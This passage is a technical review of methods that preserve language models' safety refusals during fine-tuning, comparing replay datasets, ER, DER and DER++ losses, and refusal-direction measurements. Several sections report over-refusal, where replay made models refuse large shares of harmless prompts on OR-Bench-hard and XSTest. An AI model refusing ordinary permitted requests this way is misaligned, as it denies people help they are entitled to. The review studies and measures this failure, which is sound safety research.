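The formula holds for any two datasets of this form, so the argument depends on both parts being small. Fang and colleagues could check this only for OLMo 2, whose developers published its training data. They used MAUVE, which scores the similarity of two collections of text from 0 to 1. The generated prompts scored 0.455 against the original prompts, while three public datasets averaged 0.293. For answers, the scores were 0.646 and 0.244.

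The generated data are clearly closer to the original, but a score of 0.455 is weak support for the paper's claim that the query shift is minimal. For the alignment residual, the paper relies mostly on language models' general ability to fit their training data. This argument is least convincing for the most important prompts, those the model has not learned to refuse reliably. The formula also assumes that every answer comes from the model's ordinary distribution, but up to half of the answers in the final replay set were revised.

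### Results on four models

Fang and colleagues fine-tuned four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on five tasks: two sets of mathematics problems, a sentence-completion test, a pronoun test and medical exam questions. Each run used between 7,168 and 10,240 examples, 10% of them replayed safety examples. They repeated each run three times. Their harmful score is the percentage of responses that WildGuard flags as unsafe across four sets of safety test prompts, so it is close to an ASR. For comparison, they also replayed two public datasets, Aegis and BeaverTails. The table gives the mean harmful score over the five tasks.

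| Model | Before fine-tuning | No replay | Aegis | BeaverTails | Original data | GR-SAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 2.53 | 14.01 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3 | 3.73 | 6.28 | 3.62 | 31.60 | – | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5 | 12.39 | 16.41 | 11.78 | 42.21 | – | 10.70 |
| Mistral | 37.25 | 45.54 | 12.81 | 43.42 | – | 13.68 |

The generated data lowered the harmful score in all four models. On OLMo 2 it did about as well as the original data, since the 0.1-point difference is within the usual variation between runs. Accuracy on the new tasks mostly changed by less than a point, but Mistral's accuracy on the pronoun test fell from 82.4% to 73.1%, although its runs varied widely.

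Llama 3's result is too good to be preservation alone. If replay had only kept the old refusals in place, the score would have stayed near the 3.73% that Llama had before fine-tuning, but it fell to 0.58%. An ablation, in which Fang and colleagues added the processing steps one by one, explains why:

| Replay set for Llama 3 | Mean harmful score (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 6.28 |
| Generated data, unprocessed | 5.91 |
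| After all three filters | 5.99 |
| After the filters, without the unsafe answers | 4.99 |
| After the filters, with the unsafe answers revised | 0.58 |

Replaying Llama's own answers unchanged did very little for its safety, and the filters didn't help. Nearly all of the improvement came from teaching the model to refuse requests it had previously answered. OLMo 2 is a better example of replay in the strict sense. It seldom gave unsafe answers to begin with, and the unprocessed data alone lowered its score from 0.95% to 0.55%.

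Teaching new refusals may also make a model refuse harmless requests, which is called over-refusal. One of the generated requests asks for a vivid description of a murder scene for a crime novel. Llama agreed to help, and Fang and colleagues treat this as a failure that needs correcting, though many people would call the request borderline benign. The experiment did not measure over-refusal, and none of its five tasks would reveal it, because mathematics problems and multiple-choice questions look nothing like harmful requests.

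Part of GR-SAP's improvement could be indiscriminate refusal. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, a replay set with 350 harmful and 150 benign prompts greatly reduced Mistral's ASR when the model trained directly on the supplied answers. But it also raised the over-refusal rate on a hard set of benign prompts to an average of 53.4 points above the original model's.

Fang and colleagues also varied the replay fraction between 0 and 0.3 for OLMo 2 and Llama 3. A fraction of 0.1 was enough, and larger fractions were often worse. After training on the easier mathematics problems, OLMo 2's harmful score on WildJailbreak fell from 2.94% without replay to 1.67% at a fraction of 0.1. Llama 3's rose from 0.86% at 0.1 to 8.07% at 0.3.

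This increase is strange because the total number of examples was fixed, so a larger replay fraction also meant less training on the new task. Fang and colleagues suggest that the additional data introduce noise that blurs the model's safety boundaries. Their theory doesn't predict the increase. The theory bounds the loss of safety by a sum with one term proportional to (1 − r)/r, where r is the replay fraction, and that ratio falls from 9 to about 2.3 as r rises from 0.1 to 0.3.

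A shortage of difficult requests may also have contributed. At a fraction of 0.3, a balanced set for this task would need about 1,075 of them. If Llama produced fewer, easy requests would have made up the rest, and these had done little for its safety.

### Why public safety data can make a model less safe

Replaying BeaverTails raised Llama's harmful score to 31.60%, about five times the score without replay. The score rose even though Fang and colleagues had removed every example labeled unsafe, and even though one of the four test sets came from BeaverTails. They attribute the increase to low-quality and noisy examples.

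A more specific explanation is that a safe answer doesn't have to be a refusal. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (Pham, Thalanki and colleagues, 2025) used WildGuard to sort safety examples into four types. The examples came from the set of 2,483 by Bianchi and colleagues that Qi and colleagues had used in their 2023 trial of safety replay.

| Request | Answer | Example from the dataset |
|---|---|---|
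| Harmful | Refuses | Asked for steps to steal from a Starbucks, the answer declines |
| Harmful | Complies safely | Asked about religious customs that others find intolerable, the answer names some and urges respect |
| Benign | Refuses | Asked about the laws on store robberies in Kentucky, the answer only warns that robbery is illegal |
| Benign | Complies | Asked to show how to cook something, the answer offers to help |

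Pham and colleagues added 50 examples of one type at a time to ordinary fine-tuning data, with ten random samples for each type. Adding refusals of harmful requests reduced harm the most, and helpfulness stayed about the same whichever type they added.

A safety label doesn't distinguish between these types. Safe compliance with harmful requests may be particularly risky to replay because it starts the same way as a helpful answer. The opening tokens strongly influence the rest of a response, so a model that learns to start answering harmful prompts may go on to write something much worse than the mild answer in the dataset. Refusals of benign requests, by contrast, directly teach over-refusal.

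Pham and colleagues also tried to repair BeaverTails by having GPT-4o mini, a small commercial model, rewrite answers to harmful prompts as refusals where the original answers were labeled unsafe. This produced about 3,000 examples for roughly 70 cents. Replaying them led to a lower ASR than replaying the examples labeled safe, whatever the number of examples. This suggests that a public dataset can be a useful source of prompts even if its answers are unsuitable. However, the two sets differed in their prompts as well as their answers, so the comparison doesn't prove that the answers were the problem.

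Other datasets besides BeaverTails have also had mixed results. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) added random samples from Aegis, BeaverTails and a third public dataset while training three models on seven tasks. Depending on the combination of dataset, model and task, safety improved a lot, hardly changed or got worse. In Fang and colleagues' experiments, Aegis helped three models but raised OLMo 2's harmful score from 0.95% to 2.53%. A good result on one model is therefore weak evidence that the same dataset will suit another.

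### Refusals from every category of harm

Pham and colleagues' main experiment tested whether careful selection could make a small replay set more effective. They added 50 to 1,000 safety examples from Bianchi and colleagues' set to 20,000 Alpaca instructions and trained a LoRA adapter for Llama 2 7B on the mixture. A language model assigned each safety example to one or more categories of harm.

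Pham and colleagues compared random selection with methods that take examples from every category. One method draws the same number at random from each. Another, which they call Cossim, uses examples from BeaverTails to define each category and picks the candidates whose embeddings are on average most similar to those examples. They also tested versions of both methods that used only refusals of harmful requests. A reward model scored responses to 700 harmful prompts on a scale from 0 (no harm) to 4 (severe harm). Without any safety examples, the average score was 2.37.

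| Selection method | 50 examples | 100 | 150 | 250 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.16 | 1.84 | 1.48 | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| Equal numbers per category | 2.13 | 1.82 | 1.32 | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| Equal numbers per category, refusals only | 2.07 | 1.59 | 1.19 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Cossim, refusals only | 2.06 | 1.39 | 1.44 | 0.83 | 0.52 |

Selection mattered most with 100 or 150 examples. With 1,000, random selection was almost as good as the best method.

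In their abstract, Pham and colleagues claim up to 41% less harmfulness with only 0.05% more training data. The 41% matches the drop from 2.37 to 1.39 with 100 Cossim refusals, so the baseline is a model trained with no safety examples. Compared with 100 random examples, the reduction is about 24%. The 0.05% also seems wrong, since 100 examples are 0.5% of 20,000. The 1.39 comes from a single selection, and the same method scored slightly worse with 150 examples. The results for refusals drawn equally from each category are more reliable, because Pham and colleagues sampled those several times. With 150 of them, the score was 1.19, about 20% lower than with random selection.

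These results may not apply directly to situation (a). The main experiment seems to have used the base version of Llama 2, which would have had few refusals to forget, so it was probably learning to refuse for the first time from the safety examples. In a smaller test on the aligned Llama 3 Instruct, 100 refusals drawn equally from each category gave a score of 0.70, against 0.83 for random selection. The relative improvement was similar, but it came from a much lower starting point.

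Unlike Fang and colleagues, Pham and colleagues measured over-refusal, using XSTest, a collection of harmless prompts with alarming wording. The over-refusal rate rose as they added safety examples, while each further example did less to reduce harm. Restricting the set to refusals does not avoid over-refusal, and without borderline benign prompts, nothing in the set counteracts it.

### Prompts the model already refuses

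Refusal-only sampling ignores how the model responds to a prompt before fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues sorted harmful prompts from Aegis into easy ones, which the model already refused, and hard ones, which it answered unsafely. They gave every prompt the same refusal as its target answer, so that only the prompts differed. In all three models, replaying hard prompts led to a lower attack success rate than replaying easy ones.

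DataRx is a finer version of this test. Zhang and colleagues take the model's internal activations at the end of each prompt and answer, h(d), and compare them with the average activations for a small set of refusals, C_r, and a small set of harmful answers, C_c:

s(d) = cos(h(d), C_r) − cos(h(d), C_c)

They average this score over all layers. For each candidate prompt, they subtract the score of the model's own answer from the score of the dataset's answer. A large difference means that the dataset's answer is much more like a refusal than the model's own. When Zhang and colleagues chose BeaverTails examples this way and added them at 1%, Llama 3's average ASR after fine-tuning was 13.70%, compared with 59.23% for random BeaverTails examples. So BeaverTails contains useful examples, but a random sample seems to include too few of them.

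If a dataset contains a refusal of a harmless request that the model answers properly, DataRx would rank that example highly because the difference in scores is large. A developer would need to check that the selected prompts are really harmful, or training on the replay set could very efficiently teach the model to over-refuse.

*Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* uses the opposite rule. Its replay set includes only harmful prompts that the original model already refuses and benign prompts that it already answers. These easy prompts keep existing refusals in training, whereas hard prompts extend refusals to requests that the model used to answer. A developer who is satisfied with what the original model refuses and answers should probably favour easy prompts, even if hard ones give a lower attack success rate.

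### Replaying answers from the latest model

Training a model on several tasks in a row changes it each time, so the developer must choose which version writes the replayed answers. In *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Self-Synthesized Rehearsal* (2024), the base model writes new examples by imitating a few samples, and the latest version of the model then rewrites the answers.

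Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning*, also use the latest version, but they start with prompts from the earlier tasks. After each task the model answers these prompts, and a scoring rule ranks the answers. The best answers go into the training data for the next task, where the model learns from them with the ordinary cross-entropy loss. One scoring rule applies each task's own accuracy measure. The alternative needs no correct answers and uses the model's confidence, which is the average log-probability of the tokens in its answer:

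r(x, y) = (1/|y|) Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The reasoning is that a model forgets less if its outputs on old prompts change less. Answers to which the model already assigns high probability have a small loss, so training on them changes the weights only slightly and moves them back towards those of the previous version of the model.

Chen and colleagues trained three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on a sequence of eight tasks. They measured forgetting by the average change in accuracy on each earlier task between the moment the model had learned it and the end of the sequence. For Qwen2.5 7B the results were:

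| Replay | Change in accuracy on earlier tasks (points) |
|---|---|
| None | −13.93 |
| Original answers, 1% | −4.27 |
| Model's most accurate answers, 1% | −2.29 |
| Model's most confident answers, 1% | −2.08 |
| Original answers, 10% | −1.37 |
| Model's most accurate answers, 10% | −0.65 |
| Model's least accurate answers, 10% | −3.47 |

Replaying the model's own answers reduced forgetting more than replaying the original ones, but only after filtering. When Chen and colleagues replayed the lowest-scoring answers instead, the model forgot more than it did with the original answers. Filtering by confidence failed on one of the arithmetic tasks, where the model often gave wrong answers with high confidence.

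They did not test the method on safety, and both findings are reasons for caution. A model can answer a harmful request with complete confidence, so a developer would need a safety classifier such as WildGuard to filter the answers. Having the latest version of the model write the answers is also riskier for refusals than for ordinary tasks. If the previous round of fine-tuning has weakened a refusal, the latest version may write a harmful answer instead. The classifier could remove that answer, but the replay set would then lose an example of the refusal that needs protection. Answers from the original aligned model seem safer for replaying an old safety policy.

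### Finding the examples that new training damages

All the selection methods so far choose safety examples before fine-tuning starts, when nobody knows which refusals the new data will weaken. Bai, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *An Efficient Rehearsal Scheme for Catastrophic Forgetting Mitigation during Multi-stage Fine-tuning*, choose examples during training instead. They look for "collateral damage", meaning old examples that the earlier model f got right and the model in training f′ gets wrong. For tasks without a single correct answer, they use the loss on an example z:

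loss(f, z) < τ and loss(f′, z) > τ

They set the threshold τ so that 90% of the old examples had a lower loss under the earlier model.

Running the current model on all the old data to find the damage would take a lot of compute. Bai and colleagues avoid this by dividing the old data into groups, for example by language or topic, and estimating the rate of damage in each group from the examples they replay. These examples pass through the model during training anyway, so recording whether each one is damaged takes no extra compute. If n_k examples from group k have been replayed and u_k of them were damaged, the estimated rate is u_k/n_k. Bai and colleagues then replay more examples from the groups with higher rates.

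Safety replay could use harm categories as groups. Suppose the model has replayed 40 malware prompts and 40 fraud prompts, and the loss on the stored refusal has risen above the threshold for 12 of the malware prompts and 2 of the fraud prompts. The estimated rates are 30% and 5%, so if both categories are equally common, malware prompts would be six times as likely to appear in the next round. This could be useful because the 2023 experiment by Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning weakens refusals more in some categories than in others.

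Bai and colleagues tested three cases: judging whether one sentence follows from another, answering questions, and translating into English. With the same amount of computation, their method balanced old and new performance better than random replay in all three, and it replayed at least twice as many damaged examples. Several more elaborate methods did no better than random replay because choosing examples left less computation for training. When the data had no natural groups, automatic clustering worked about as well.

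None of these tests involved safety, and Bai and colleagues warn that focusing on the worst-affected groups might hide damage to small ones. The method also needs a large store of old examples. Someone fine-tuning an open model would have to use generated or public data instead.

*Replay on Demand* (Thede, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to further pretraining. The method concentrates replay on the sources the model is forgetting and increases it as forgetting appears. It matched or improved on carefully tuned fixed mixtures, but again the aim was to preserve general ability, not refusals.

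### Safety examples for a narrow policy

Situation (b), a new and narrow safety policy, may need more specific examples. In a related case, *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that training on data that were appropriate in a research setting made four models behave worse in a privacy-sensitive one. The researchers tried adding 500 to 4,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset, and separately the 2,483 examples by Bianchi and colleagues. The bad behaviour remained common even when safety examples outnumbered new ones four to one, and adding more safety examples did not steadily reduce it.

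A general safety dataset may contain few prompts near the part of the refusal boundary that the new data change. If a model is learning to refuse requests for personalised drug dosages, replaying requests for bomb recipes and phishing emails would probably do little to keep it responding correctly to other prompts about drugs. More relevant examples would be requests for help making illegal drugs, which the old policy refuses, and general questions about medicines, which the model should still answer. A limited search found no test of any of these selection methods on a policy like the dosage rule.

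## How replayed examples enter the training loss

A training program can use replayed examples to teach the model either to write the stored answers or to give every possible next token the same score as the original model did. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, tried both methods on Mistral 7B, using the same 500 examples while the model learned three ordinary tasks. Training on the answers gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 1.0% and an over-refusal rate of 66.4%, while training on the scores gave an ASR of 46.7% and an over-refusal rate of 18.1%.

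Their experiment concerns situation (a), in which an aligned model learns ordinary tasks. So does *Unforgotten Safety*, the other main study of these methods.

### Stored answers and stored scores

Before choosing a token, a language model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

A loss that includes both kinds of replay has three terms:

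L = CE(task answers) + β · CE(replayed answers) + α · MSE(current logits, stored logits)

CE is the cross-entropy loss of ordinary supervised fine-tuning. MSE is the mean squared error, which here means the average squared difference between the logits of the model in training and the logits that an earlier model, the teacher, produced for the same text. Switching β and α on and off gives four methods:

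| Method | β | α | Replay loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-only training | 0 | 0 | None |
| Experience replay (ER) | 1 | 0 | Cross-entropy on the stored answers |
| Dark Experience Replay (DER) | 0 | 1 | Squared error on the stored logits |
| DER++ | 1 | 1 | Both |

Experience replay (ER) is the older method. *Continual Learning with Strong Experience Replay* (2023) defines its loss as the average loss on the current data plus the average loss on the stored data. Most of the replay experiments described so far used a version of ER.

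*Dark Experience for General Continual Learning* (Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues, 2020) introduced DER, using image classifiers. Storing a classifier's logits preserves relations between classes that a label omits, such as that a particular picture of a 2 looks rather like a 3. DER matches logits rather than probabilities because softmax discards information. For example, adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

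Buzzega and colleagues saved logits throughout training, so after a sudden change in the data, some of them could be heavily biased by the network's training on previous tasks. They added the correct labels in DER++ to offset this bias. DER and DER++ gave the best results in almost all of their tests.

When the network is a language model, researchers usually build the replay set before fine-tuning, so all the stored logits come from one teacher, the starting model. The logits also take up far more space. A classifier with ten classes produces ten logits per image, but a language model with a vocabulary of 32,000 produces 32,000 for each token of an answer. At two bytes each, the logits for 500 answers of 100 tokens take up 3.2 gigabytes.

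### What the model learns from each

Suppose that the original model, given a certain harmful request, opens with "I" (as in "I cannot") 60% of the time and with "Sure" 40% of the time. The stored answer is a refusal that begins with "I". For the cross-entropy term, the gradient with respect to the logit of token i is

∂CE/∂zᵢ = pᵢ − yᵢ

where yᵢ is 1 for the token in the stored answer and 0 for every other token. For "I" this is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4. Gradient descent therefore raises that logit from the first step, and goes on raising it until the model opens with "I" almost every time.

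For the squared-error term the gradient is

∂MSE/∂zᵢ = (2/V)(zᵢ − zᵢ*)

where zᵢ* is the stored logit and V is the size of the vocabulary. At the start of training the two logits are equal and the gradient is zero. *Two to Tango* (2026) notes the same property in a closely related loss, which uses the KL divergence from the starting model. If the new task then shifts the split to 30% and 70%, the DER term pushes it back towards 60% and 40% and no further.

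ER can thus make a model safer than it was, but it can also overshoot. DER can only restore the model's original behaviour, so the 40% chance of a harmful opening remains. But DER preserves the model's full range of refusals, including those that begin "Sorry" or "Unfortunately", while ER favours the one wording in the replay set.

This difference matters for situation (b), in which the model learns a new safety policy. If the new policy changes the right answer to a replayed prompt, training on the old logits would push the model back toward its old answer. A developer using DER would have to remove such prompts first, whereas one using ER could keep them and rewrite the answers.

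### The weight of one replayed example

How much a replayed example counts depends on how the program averages the loss. Take a batch of 15 task examples and 1 replayed example, all of the same length. If the program simply mixes them together, the loss is

L = (1/16)(ℓ₁ + … + ℓ₁₅ + ℓᵣ)

and the replayed example has 1/16 of the weight. If the program averages the two groups separately and β is 1, the loss is

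L = (1/15)(ℓ₁ + … + ℓ₁₅) + ℓᵣ

and the one replayed example has as much weight as all 15 task examples together. To get the balance of the simple mixture, β would have to be 1/15. In general, a simple mixture with replay fraction r corresponds to β = r/(1 − r), which is about 0.11 for the mixture in *GR-SAP*, where r was 0.1.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado averaged the loss separately over the task examples and the replayed examples, and weighted the replay average by β = 1. They had 500 replayed examples for every 5,000 task examples, so a simple mixture would have corresponded to β = 0.1.

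The true weight lies between those values because some minibatches (the groups of examples that the program processes at once) contain no replayed examples and so have no replay loss. About 78% of random minibatches of 16 would contain at least one, so replay would have about 0.78 times the weight of the task on average. With minibatches of 4, those figures would fall to 32% and 0.32. A developer who uses smaller minibatches to fit the training onto a cheaper GPU would therefore weaken the replay without changing β.

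The high weight of the replayed answers may help explain why ER caused so much over-refusal in this experiment. This is an inference, since Ruellan and Benavides-Prado did not try other values of β or a simple mixture.

Setting α and β both to 1 doesn't make the two replay terms equally strong either. The squared error is an average over the whole vocabulary, so a change of 4 in one of 32,000 logits adds only 16/32,000 = 0.0005 to it. Training usually changes many logits at once, which makes the term larger, but its strength relative to the cross-entropy term is hard to predict.

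### Three tasks, one after another

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado fine-tuned two aligned models, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on Python code, summaries of German texts and science questions. For each task, they trained a rank-16 LoRA adapter with three passes over 5,000 examples, then merged it into the model before starting the next task.

The three tasks can come in six orders. Task-only training and DER++ covered all six, while ER and DER covered three. Two of those three orders end with the science questions and one ends with code.

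The same 500 replayed examples accompanied every task, so the model had seen each one nine times by the end of a sequence. The examples came from WildJailbreak, a publicly available safety dataset, and consisted of 350 harmful prompts with refusals and 150 benign prompts with helpful answers. ER trained the model on the dataset's answers. For DER, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado ran the original model over the same answers and stored its logits.

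Adding the replay set also changed the training in ways unrelated to safety. It raised the number of weight updates per task from 936 to 1,032, and the replay program, unlike the ordinary one, did not group examples by length. To measure the effect of these changes, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado ran a matched control in which the replayed examples kept their usual places in the batches but did not count toward the loss.

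Attack success rate (ASR) was measured on 240 harmful requests from HarmBench. Over-refusal was measured on 500 prompts from OR-Bench-hard, a set of benign prompts that models often refuse by mistake, and on the 250 benign prompts in XSTest. The table gives percentages averaged over three orders.

| Training | Mistral: ASR | Mistral: OR-Bench-hard | Mistral: XSTest | Llama: ASR | Llama: OR-Bench-hard | Llama: XSTest |
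|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1 | 13.0 | 4.8 | 5.8 | 72.4 | 4.8 |
| Task only | 69.6 | 3.9 | 2.8 | 38.3 | 11.1 | 3.5 |
| Matched control | 71.2 | 4.9 | 2.5 | 41.7 | 8.3 | 3.5 |
| ER | 1.0 | 66.4 | 28.0 | 1.2 | 77.2 | 24.9 |
| DER | 46.7 | 18.1 | 7.9 | 4.9 | 74.9 | 4.5 |
| DER++ | 7.1 | 60.5 | 17.3 | 1.4 | 72.3 | 10.5 |

The matched control's results are close to those of task-only training in every column, so the differences between the methods come from the replay losses rather than the extra updates.

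Task-only training made both models refuse fewer harmful and benign requests. Llama answered far more harmful requests than before, but it also stopped refusing most of the benign prompts in OR-Bench-hard. DER prevented both changes. With DER, Mistral still answered almost half of the harmful requests, and Llama still refused three quarters of the difficult benign ones, preserving an over-refusal that some may consider a fault.

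The original Mistral already refused every harmful prompt in the replay set, yet training on those refusals with ER made it refuse nearly all of the HarmBench requests that it used to answer. Choosing prompts that the model already handles well is therefore not enough to keep its refusal behavior unchanged.

The kinds of prompts in the replay set may have added to the over-refusal. In WildJailbreak, a "vanilla" prompt is a direct request, and an "adversarial" prompt is written in the elaborate style of a jailbreak. The replay set paired vanilla harmful prompts with refusals and adversarial benign prompts with answers. It had no examples that taught the model to answer short, direct questions that only sound dangerous, which make up XSTest. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado did not test this explanation.

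They did test a replay set with equal numbers of harmful and benign prompts, using DER++ on Mistral in two of the orders.

| Order of tasks | Harmful : benign | ASR | OR-Bench-hard | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science, summaries, code | 70 : 30 | 8.3 | 58.8 | 17.6 |
| | 50 : 50 | 13.8 | 48.0 | 16.0 |
| Summaries, code, science | 70 : 30 | 6.7 | 64.6 | 17.6 |
| | 50 : 50 | 7.9 | 50.0 | 16.8 |

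Using more benign examples reduced over-refusal on OR-Bench-hard by 11 to 15 points but raised the attack success rate by 1 to 6 points. The model still refused about half of the benign prompts in OR-Bench-hard, compared with 13.0% before fine-tuning, and its XSTest results hardly changed. The proportion of benign prompts therefore explains only part of the over-refusal.

ER made Mistral refuse two thirds of OR-Bench-hard, but a developer who checked only ASR and task accuracy would have no reason to suspect it. Mistral's final code score was between 53.2 and 54.1 with every method Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used. The models also forgot slightly less with replay: earlier tasks lost at most 1.2 points on average between their best and final scores, compared with up to 2.3 without it.

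### Task order, other tests and a third model

Without replay, the damage depended heavily on task order. Mistral's final ASR ranged from 57.9% to 76.2% and Llama's from 19.6% to 52.1%. The two orders that ended with science questions gave the highest rates on both models.

Fine-tuning on science questions raised Llama's attack success rate only from 5.8% to 10.4% when it came first, but the final rate averaged 47.7% when it came last. Testing a task on its own can therefore badly underestimate its effect on a model that has already been fine-tuned on other tasks.

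The damage also occurred when the tasks were all of the same kind. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado trained each model on three successive batches of Python code, 5,000 examples in total, the attack success rate rose by 17.5 points on Mistral and 22.9 on Llama.

With DER++, the order had almost no effect on ASR. Across all six orders, final ASR was between 6.2% and 8.8% on Mistral and between 0.8% and 2.1% on Llama. Over-refusal varied more, from 56.0% to 67.8% on OR-Bench-hard for Mistral.

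Results were similar on three further sets of harmful requests. The original Mistral model answered 35.8% to 43.1% of them harmfully, compared with 30.3% to 39.0% after DER and 0.0% to 2.0% after ER. The one exception was Llama's ASR on the harmful prompts in OR-Bench, which rose slightly after DER++, from 4.1% to 4.7%. When one of the orders was repeated with three random seeds, ASR varied much less between seeds than between methods.

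The third model, Gemma-2-9B-IT, was already very safe, and Ruellan and Benavides-Prado compared all the methods on it in only one order.

| Training | ASR | OR-Bench-hard | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.1 | 79.0 | 16.0 |
| Task only | 15.4 | 60.6 | 18.0 |
| ER | 1.2 | 91.6 | 26.8 |
| DER | 2.1 | 82.4 | 17.2 |
| DER++ | 2.5 | 78.6 | 16.8 |

ER again had the lowest ASR and the most over-refusal, though it beat DER on ASR by only two prompts out of 240. DER++ looks better here than on the other two models because its over-refusal stayed close to the original on both tests. This order was also the worst of the six for task-only training, whose ASR averaged 8.5% across all six.

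The experiment kept several choices fixed, including the size and source of the replay set, the adapter rank, and the values of α and β. Automated classifiers judged every answer, and no human checked the classifiers for errors. The harmful prompts were fixed in advance, so the low rates don't measure how well the model resists an attacker who adapts to it.

### Combining the two losses

If the two replay losses worked independently, adding the ER loss would lower the ASR by the same number of points whether or not the DER loss was present. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado measured the departure from this as

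interaction = (DER++ − DER) − (ER − task only)

For Mistral's ASR this is

(7.1 − 46.7) − (1.0 − 69.6) = −39.6 + 68.6 = +29.0

The experience replay (ER) loss lowered the attack success rate by 68.6 points on its own, but by only 39.6 points when the dark experience replay (DER) loss was also used. Together, the two losses therefore lowered the rate by 29.0 points less than the sum of their separate reductions, an interaction of +29.0. The interaction for Llama was +33.6. With the matched control in place of task-only training, the two interactions were +30.6 and +37.0, respectively.

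Most of this interaction arises because an ASR cannot fall below zero. With DER, Llama's ASR was already down to 4.9%, so adding the ER loss could lower it by at most 4.9 points, compared with the 37.1 points it lowered ASR by when used alone. The interaction therefore had to be at least 32.2 points, and it was only 1.4 points above that. On Mistral, the minimum was 21.9 points, and the actual interaction was 7.1 points larger, a difference that the limit does not explain.

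The over-refusal result is more informative because the rates on XSTest were far below 100%. On Mistral, the ER loss raised over-refusal by 25.2 points on its own and by 9.4 points when combined with the DER loss. The interaction was −15.7 points for Mistral and −15.5 for Llama. This suggests that matching the original logits limits the over-refusal that ER causes, at least on XSTest. On OR-Bench-hard, this effect was weak for Mistral, which still refused 60.5% of the prompts after training with DER++.

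A developer could probably find a better compromise by trying positive values of α and β other than 1. Buzzega and colleagues got stable results with both at 0.5 in the original image experiments, but that value may not suit a language model, whose logits and cross-entropy have different scales.

### Changes inside the model

Looking inside the model for signs that its refusals have survived would be quicker than testing its answers. Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that refusal in 13 open models depended on a single direction in their activations, the vectors that a model computes at each layer as it processes text. Removing this direction eliminated nearly all refusals of harmful prompts, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones.

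Ruellan and Benavides-Prado measured the direction in each model before and after fine-tuning. They took the average activation for 112 harmful prompts and subtracted the average for 112 harmless ones:

r = mean(x | harmful) − mean(x | harmless)

The cosine similarity between the old and new directions is 1 if the direction has not turned at all. They then tested how much the model's refusals depended on the new direction by removing it from every activation,

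x′ = x − r̂ r̂ᵀx

where r̂ is r scaled to length 1, and counting the refusals of 60 other harmful prompts before and after. The second and fourth columns below give the share of refusals that disappeared.

| Training | Mistral: similarity | Mistral: refusals removed | Llama: similarity | Llama: refusals removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.000 | 42% | 1.000 | 69% |
| Task only | 0.737 | −29% | 0.891 | 65% |
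| ER | 0.718 | 19% | 0.827 | 6% |
| DER | 0.976 | 32% | 0.995 | 71% |
| DER++ | 0.960 | 30% | 0.992 | 54% |

(The −29% means that refusals increased. Mistral refused only about 15% of these prompts after task-only training, so the actual increase was roughly four points.)

On Mistral, ER and task-only training turned the direction about equally far, but the ASR was 1.0% with ER and 69.6% with task-only training. DER barely changed the direction, but the ASR was still 46.7%. Similarity to the original direction shows how much the model has changed, but it doesn't show whether the change made it safer.

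The Llama result after ER is stranger, because the model refused practically all of the harmful prompts, yet removing the direction took away only 6% of those refusals. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado got almost the same figure with three random seeds. Perhaps the refusals after ER rely on several directions. But the researchers extracted the direction at only one layer, and a different direction or layer might explain the refusals just as well. On Gemma, removing the direction also affected fewer refusals after ER (15%) than after DER (59%).

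### Comparing DER with other continual-learning methods

In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues compared DER with five other methods. They began with the base version of Llama 2 7B, which has no safety training, and taught it to refuse with 10,000 WildJailbreak examples, half harmful and half borderline benign. They then fine-tuned this model on one of three tasks: grade-school mathematics, judging whether a film review is positive, or writing Python code. The first two tasks had 5,000 examples each and the third had 10,000.

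Three of the methods use stored safety examples, which amounted to 5% of the task data:

- DER matches the aligned model's logits on them.
- Refresh Learning trains on their answers, much like ER, but makes the model unlearn a little before each update.
- A-GEM never trains on them directly. It uses them to correct the update for the new task.

A-GEM computes one gradient g for the task and another, gₛ, for the stored safety examples. If the two point in opposing directions, so that gᵀgₛ is negative, it replaces g with

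g − (gᵀgₛ ÷ ‖gₛ‖²) gₛ

This removes the part of the update that would raise the loss on the safety examples.

The other three methods store no examples. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for the safety training. Learning without Forgetting (LwF) keeps the model's internal activations on the new task close to those of the aligned model. MagMax merges the models after training and keeps the larger of the two changes to each weight.

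In the table, ASR is an average over three sets of harmful prompts, and "score" is the percentage of test items the model got right.

| Method | Mathematics: ASR | Mathematics: score | Reviews: ASR | Reviews: score | Code: ASR | Code: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 66.0 | 24.8 | 6.2 | 95.4 | 46.4 | 20.7 |
| DER | 0.5 | 22.0 | 0.7 | 94.4 | 0.5 | 18.9 |
| Refresh Learning | 0.2 | 22.0 | 0.2 | 87.3 | 0.0 | 20.1 |
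| A-GEM | 0.9 | 22.6 | 1.6 | 95.4 | 0.4 | 20.7 |
| EWC | 44.8 | 23.8 | 1.6 | 92.2 | 8.7 | 8.5 |
| LwF | 2.7 | 20.4 | 2.1 | 94.5 | 4.3 | 18.9 |
| MagMax | 16.0 | 22.8 | 2.2 | 90.4 | 9.3 | 14.6 |

All three methods that used stored examples kept the attack success rate below 2%. Every run included warmup, with the learning rate rising gradually over the first tenth of training, so warmup alone did little to protect this model. Qi and colleagues had found warmup very effective on Llama-2-7B-Chat, whose refusals came from much more extensive alignment training.

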